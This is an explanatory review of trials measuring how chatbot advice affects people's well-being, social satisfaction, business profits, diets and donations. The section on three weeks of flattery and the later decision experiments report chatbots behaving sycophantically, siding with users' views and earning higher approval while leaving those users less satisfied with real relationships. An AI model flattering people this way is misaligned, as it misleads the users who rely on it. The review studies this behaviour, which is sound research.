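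Giving the chatbot personal details made a small difference. When it had them, 77.7% of people said they followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not, and well-being at the follow-up was 0.05 higher. But people who got personalized advice did no better than people who had talked about hobbies.

The trial also gives a rough idea of how often GPT-4o would have given harmful advice. The researchers trained a small language model to detect such advice, using examples graded by clinicians, career coaches and relationship counselors. That model checked every message before the participant saw it, and the chatbot rewrote any flagged message. The researchers later read the flagged messages and judged some of them potentially harmful, amounting to 0.09% of all the chatbot's messages. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one. The true rate is uncertain because the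 experts often disagreed about how harmful advice was, even though the researchers excluded those who agreed least with the others.

### What the followers' gains can show

Well-being scores improved more among people who said they had followed the chatbot's advice than among people who ignored it, but this was as true of the control group as of the advice groups. The table shows the differences in improvement.

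| | Right after the conversation | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Conversation about hobbies | 0.13 | 0.17 |

The first column is another reason not to credit the advice for the improvement. Participants filled in that survey right after the conversation, before they had time to follow any advice, but those who later reported following it had already improved more than the others. They may have enjoyed the conversation more, been more willing to change, or been more eager to please the researchers.

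The gap did widen over the next few weeks, and following the advice could be part of the reason. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that following advice might be good for people whatever it is about. Their trial cannot rule this out, because so many people in the control group followed advice too. The advice groups had 16 percentage points more followers than the control group. If following any advice raises well-being by 0.11, the advice groups' average would be only about 0.02 higher (0.16 × 0.11), which is well within the trial's interval.

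The trial is therefore good evidence that talking to a chatbot about a problem does not improve well-being more than talking to it about a hobby, but much weaker evidence that following its advice has no effect. To test whether either conversation helped, the trial would have needed another group that did not talk to a chatbot.

### Three weeks of flattery

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared different ways for a chatbot to give advice. They recruited 1,400 Americans and analyzed data from 1,364. They asked most participants, split into three groups, to have twelve conversations with a version of GPT-4o over three weeks. A fourth group used no chatbot for the study.

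The sycophantic version supported whatever the user thought, the neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging version pointed out flaws in the user's reasoning. GPT-4o tends to be agreeable even without instructions to be, so the researchers ran its neutral answers through the model a second time to remove any remaining praise.

Participants chose from 16 topics in which someone was considering or had already done something questionable, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. This was a sensible way to look for harm from flattery, because agreeing with a good plan would do little damage. But the results may overstate the effects of flattery in everyday use, where many questions are more ordinary.

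People found the sycophantic version more helpful than either of the others. They also felt better after talking to it and had stronger intentions to act on its advice. By the end of the study, they were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family.

Yet people who had used the flattering version were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who had used the neutral one. Their average rating was 5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, so the flattery does not seem to have made people withdraw from their friends.

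One possible explanation is that the chatbot took users' side in arguments and left them thinking less of the other person. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment with 1,099 people and found that a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more. They think it more likely that friends seemed less understanding when compared with a chatbot that always seemed to understand. People in the sycophantic group reported feeling almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, but the researchers did not randomly assign that feeling, so it may not be the cause.

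The finding on social satisfaction needs to be replicated. The researchers had registered social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, and they corrected the result for comparing several chatbot styles but apparently not for the number of outcomes they measured. The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ detectably in emotional well-being or in three of the four primary outcomes, including how well participants felt other people understood them.

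It is also unclear whether the sycophantic chatbot made people less satisfied with their friends or the neutral one made them more satisfied. The questions about social satisfaction were in the weekly surveys, and the group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys.

Either way, a company that went by users' preferences would probably choose the sycophantic version. When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three versions without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Approval ratings have the same problem in tests of live products.

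### A business adviser in Kenya

In the Kenyan trial, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) measured business performance, which the advice was supposed to improve. As reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, they recruited 640 small-business owners through Facebook advertisements in 2023. The businesses included poultry farms, food stalls and internet cafés. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year.

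About half the owners got unlimited access to an assistant on WhatsApp that used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The researchers had spent months adapting its instructions to Kenya. For example, it would suggest that an owner who needed money borrow from family or join a savings group instead of approaching venture capitalists. The assistant answered each question with three to five suggestions, and owners could type a suggestion's number to learn more about it.

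The other owners got business guides from the International Labour Organization. Both groups received regular reminders, so any difference was less likely to come from the attention alone. But only one owner in the study mentioned the guides when describing changes to their business, so in practice the researchers were comparing the assistant with almost no help.

Owners reported revenue and profits in three surveys before the trial and four in roughly the first two months after it began. About 97% completed all four later surveys. The researchers combined weekly and monthly figures into an index to reduce noise. They had planned in advance to compare owners who started above and below the median. The table shows the working paper's main estimates, in standard deviations.

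| Owners | Effect of the assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 |
| Low performers at the start | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| High performers at the start | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 |

Otis and colleagues calculate that revenue or profits fell by about 8% among low performers and rose by about 15% among high performers. The version later published in *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the fall at nearly 10% and says more cautiously that high performers "may have benefited by over 15%".

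In their online appendix, Otis and colleagues report p-values of 0.02 for the low performers' loss and 0.09 for the high performers' gain, after correcting for testing several effects. The evidence that the assistant harmed struggling businesses is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helped successful ones. The estimated gain is larger than the estimated loss, but profits vary much more among high performers, which makes their average harder to estimate.

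Another weakness is that owners reported their own profits, but this probably doesn't explain the low performers' loss. Owners who were grateful for the assistant, or wanted to please the researchers, would have exaggerated their profits, making low performers look better off. Such exaggeration could explain part of the high performers' gain.

The size of the harm is more puzzling, given how little advice the owners received. Most owners tried the assistant, but half of those who did sent it about nine messages or fewer. The result is possible, since a single bad pricing decision could cut a small shop's profits by 10%, but researchers should test it in another trial before anyone assumes that chatbots generally hurt struggling businesses.

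### Did the owners choose different advice?

Otis and colleagues have given two explanations for the split. In a February 2024 version of the paper, they concluded that low performers did worse because they asked for help with more challenging tasks. They dropped this explanation when they revised the paper. A program they had trained to tell low performers from high performers by the owners' messages was right only 49.2% of the time, no better than chance. The two groups also got similar advice.

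The revised explanation is that owners each received about two dozen suggestions on average and chose different ones. When surveyed about recent changes to their businesses, low performers with the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising about 12 percentage points more often than low performers without it. A shop that cuts its prices without selling more will lose money.

High performers who had the assistant were more likely to mention it when describing their changes, and they used about 20% more uncommon words than high performers without it. Otis and colleagues take these words as a sign that the owners had made changes suited to their own businesses. For example, one owner got advice on keeping the power on during blackouts, and another began renting out gaming accessories in a cyber café.

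This explanation is plausible, but figures in the online appendix count against the part about discounts and advertising. Among owners without the assistant, 41% of low performers mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with 55% of high performers. The assistant therefore raised the rate among low performers to about that of high performers. If discounts and advertising were generally bad for business, high performers would probably not use them more. These tactics may have hurt only the businesses they didn't suit, but a keyword search can't identify those businesses.

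Other evidence gives this explanation little support. The researchers had planned to use seven survey measures, including management practices, innovation and technology use, to find out how the assistant worked, but these showed no consistent pattern. Their analysis of owners' descriptions was exploratory, and they adopted the current explanation after abandoning an earlier one. They also did not randomly assign owners to cut prices or find a new source of power.

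A new trial could test the explanation by giving every owner the same assistant and randomly choosing half of them to get help deciding which suggestions to use. If the explanation is right, this help should prevent most of the low performers' losses. David Holtz, one of the paper's authors, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence that human coaches can provide this help. Alternatively, the assistant could ask about the business and recommend one change instead of five.

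Warning people may not be enough. The researchers had told owners that the assistant might give incorrect or unhelpful advice and encouraged them to think carefully about which suggestions to adopt.

### A diet chatbot and daily relationship advice

A much smaller trial, reported in *When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a language model could improve an existing chatbot that used fixed rules to comment on people's food diaries. One group used the original chatbot, another used a version in which the language model Llama 3 reworded the messages, and a third got the reworded messages plus counseling from the model about problems such as eating under stress. Eighty-one people completed the seven-week trial.

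In an earlier test, 65% of raters' responses favored the reworded messages. But neither the rewording nor the counseling consistently improved people's diets. Between the first and last weeks, the group with counseling moved about 3 percentage points closer to its calorie targets, compared with less than 1 point for the group with the basic chatbot. For sugar, the counseling group moved about 3 points further from its targets, while the basic group moved almost 3 points closer.

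The researchers made 18 comparisons between groups, and one was statistically significant, about what we would expect by chance alone. With only 26 to 28 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only an effect of at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation, far larger than advice usually produces. The trial therefore does not show that the language model was useless, but it does show that we could infer little about people's diets from the raters' preference. Llama 3 was also a small model even for 2024, so the result may not apply to newer ones.

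To study what happens when a chatbot remembers its users, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days (*Tailored to you*, 2026). The chatbot kept summaries of earlier conversations for one group, had a profile based on a long questionnaire for another, and had no personal information about the rest.

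People's views of the chatbot's competence and usefulness, and how close they felt to it, changed over the five days mainly because they kept using it, whether or not it knew anything about them. Personalization did affect how willing people were to take advice and share information. Every group used a chatbot, so the study had no comparison with what would have happened without one. It also didn't measure whether anyone's relationships improved, which is the most important outcome for relationship advice.

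In a pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that the chatbot sometimes made conversations more emotional than they needed to be, so they changed its instructions before the main study. Reading a small number of conversations first took little effort, and measuring only average satisfaction might not have revealed the problem.

### Experiments that stop at the decision

Some recent experiments measure what people choose after getting advice but don't follow them any further. Researchers can run these experiments in a day, so they can use newer models. Participants often have real money at stake, which makes their choices more informative than answers about what they would do.

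In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People rated the chatbot 0.98 standard deviations more rational than the human advisers and 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy.

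Donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and chance could easily explain these gaps. But with about 420 people making decisions, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about £8 or more, which is over a quarter of the average donation, so it could have missed a smaller effect of either kind of advice.

The conversations partly explain the result. When advisers suggested an amount, the chatbot's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the human advisers' £35.90. But when Maier and colleagues gave the same model the decision without a conversation, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. A benchmark based on asking the model once would have been badly misleading about the advice people received. In the conversations, the chatbot adapted to what each person already wanted to do, and it was more sycophantic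 than the human advisers.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give by explaining what their donations would achieve, and it was better than a professional fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money. The chatbot in the lottery experiment had no such instruction, so its small effect doesn't show that AI advice is harmless. A company that instructed its chatbot to promote something might get very different results.

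Advice can also improve decisions despite flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as forecasting the stock market or dividing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. A chatbot then discussed some of the tasks with them and was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument for their leaning than one against it.

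People nevertheless moved away from their initial leanings, by an average of 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chat. On tasks with a correct answer, their accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. The chatbot's one-sided answers seem to have contained enough useful information to outweigh the flattery. Of the 249 researchers surveyed before the results were known, 82% predicted that the chatbot would push people further in the direction they were leaning.

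This is encouraging, and it suggests that a sycophantic tone is a poor guide to how advice will affect a decision. But dividing a small sum is a clearly described task that takes a few minutes. Someone deciding whether to leave a partner may tell the chatbot only half the story, and the decision has no correct answer to check it against.

Researchers have tried to simulate the outcomes of decisions based on financial advice. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), a representative sample of people wrote requests for advice on spending and investing. The researchers gave these requests to GPT-5.2 and simulated the lifetime outcomes of following its answers, under realistic assumptions about jobs and markets.

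The advice broadly matched what economists recommend for saving over a lifetime, although it relied on simple rules and did not fully protect people's spending when their incomes fell. It also varied with the gender, financial knowledge and AI experience of the person asking. The simulation can reveal such problems decades before a trial could. But it assumes that people follow the advice, which real people often don't, so it cannot show how much better or worse off they would be.

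### Why the results differ

The table compares the four trials that followed people for weeks and measured something about their lives.

| Trial | Chatbot | Compared with | Length | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | GPT-4o | Conversation about hobbies | 2 to 3 weeks | No detectable difference in well-being |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic GPT-4o | Neutral GPT-4o | 3 weeks | Lower satisfaction with social contact |
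| Otis and colleagues | GPT-4 | Business guides | About 2 months | No detectable difference in revenue and profits |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3 | Chatbot with fixed rules | 7 weeks | No consistent difference in diet |

Strong control conditions could explain some of these results. The British control group also had a pleasant conversation and got suggestions, and the diet trial's control group already had a working chatbot. The same may be true of the AI career coach, which did not significantly outperform a written questionnaire. But this can't explain the Kenyan result, because hardly anyone there seems to have used the guides.

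The British trial is also stronger evidence than the Kenyan one that chatbot advice doesn't work, because its interval allows for only a very small advantage over talking about hobbies. The Kenyan interval runs up to 0.16 standard deviations, and Otis and colleagues point out that this includes gains as large as those from business training by people. Their assistant cost only a few dollars per owner, so even a much smaller gain could be worthwhile.

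The choice of outcome also matters. Revenue and profits are close to what the Kenyan owners wanted from the advice. In Britain, the researchers used one broad score for everyone, whether they had asked about their health, work or family. That score could have missed an improvement in the specific problem a person asked about.

In Kenya, gains for some owners may have offset losses for others. The British researchers found no sign that advice left more people seriously worse off, but they didn't compare people by how well they judged advice. If the Kenyan explanation is right, that skill could matter as much for careers and relationships as for business.

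### What these trials leave unknown

All four trials in the table used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may give better advice, but it's unclear how much this would change the results. GPT-4o rarely gave harmful advice in the British trial, so a better model could have prevented little harm, though safe advice can still be too general to help. In Kenya, a model better at identifying what a business needed might have prevented the losses, but a more persuasive one could have made them worse by convincing more owners to cut their prices. The lottery experiment used a much newer model, but it ended as soon as people had chosen an amount.

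Two or three weeks of follow-up is also too short to learn how most advice about careers or relationships turned out. Two months is a more reasonable test of a price change, but a discount might cost a shop money at first and bring in regular customers later. If that happened, some of the low performers' losses would have been temporary.

Most British participants had one conversation, at a time the researchers chose, and were paid for it. People who use chatbots on their own usually ask when a problem is bothering them, and they can come back to report that the first suggestion failed. Those later conversations might correct bad advice or persuade someone to persist with it, and a single conversation can't show which is more common.

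The longer studies don't settle this either, because none followed people for a year while they told a chatbot that remembered its earlier advice how that advice had turned out. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants had twelve conversations, but the chatbot kept no memory between them. Akbulut and colleagues tested a chatbot with a memory, but only for five days and without measuring how people's relationships turned out. The Kenyan owners could ask as many questions as they liked for two months, but most asked only a few.
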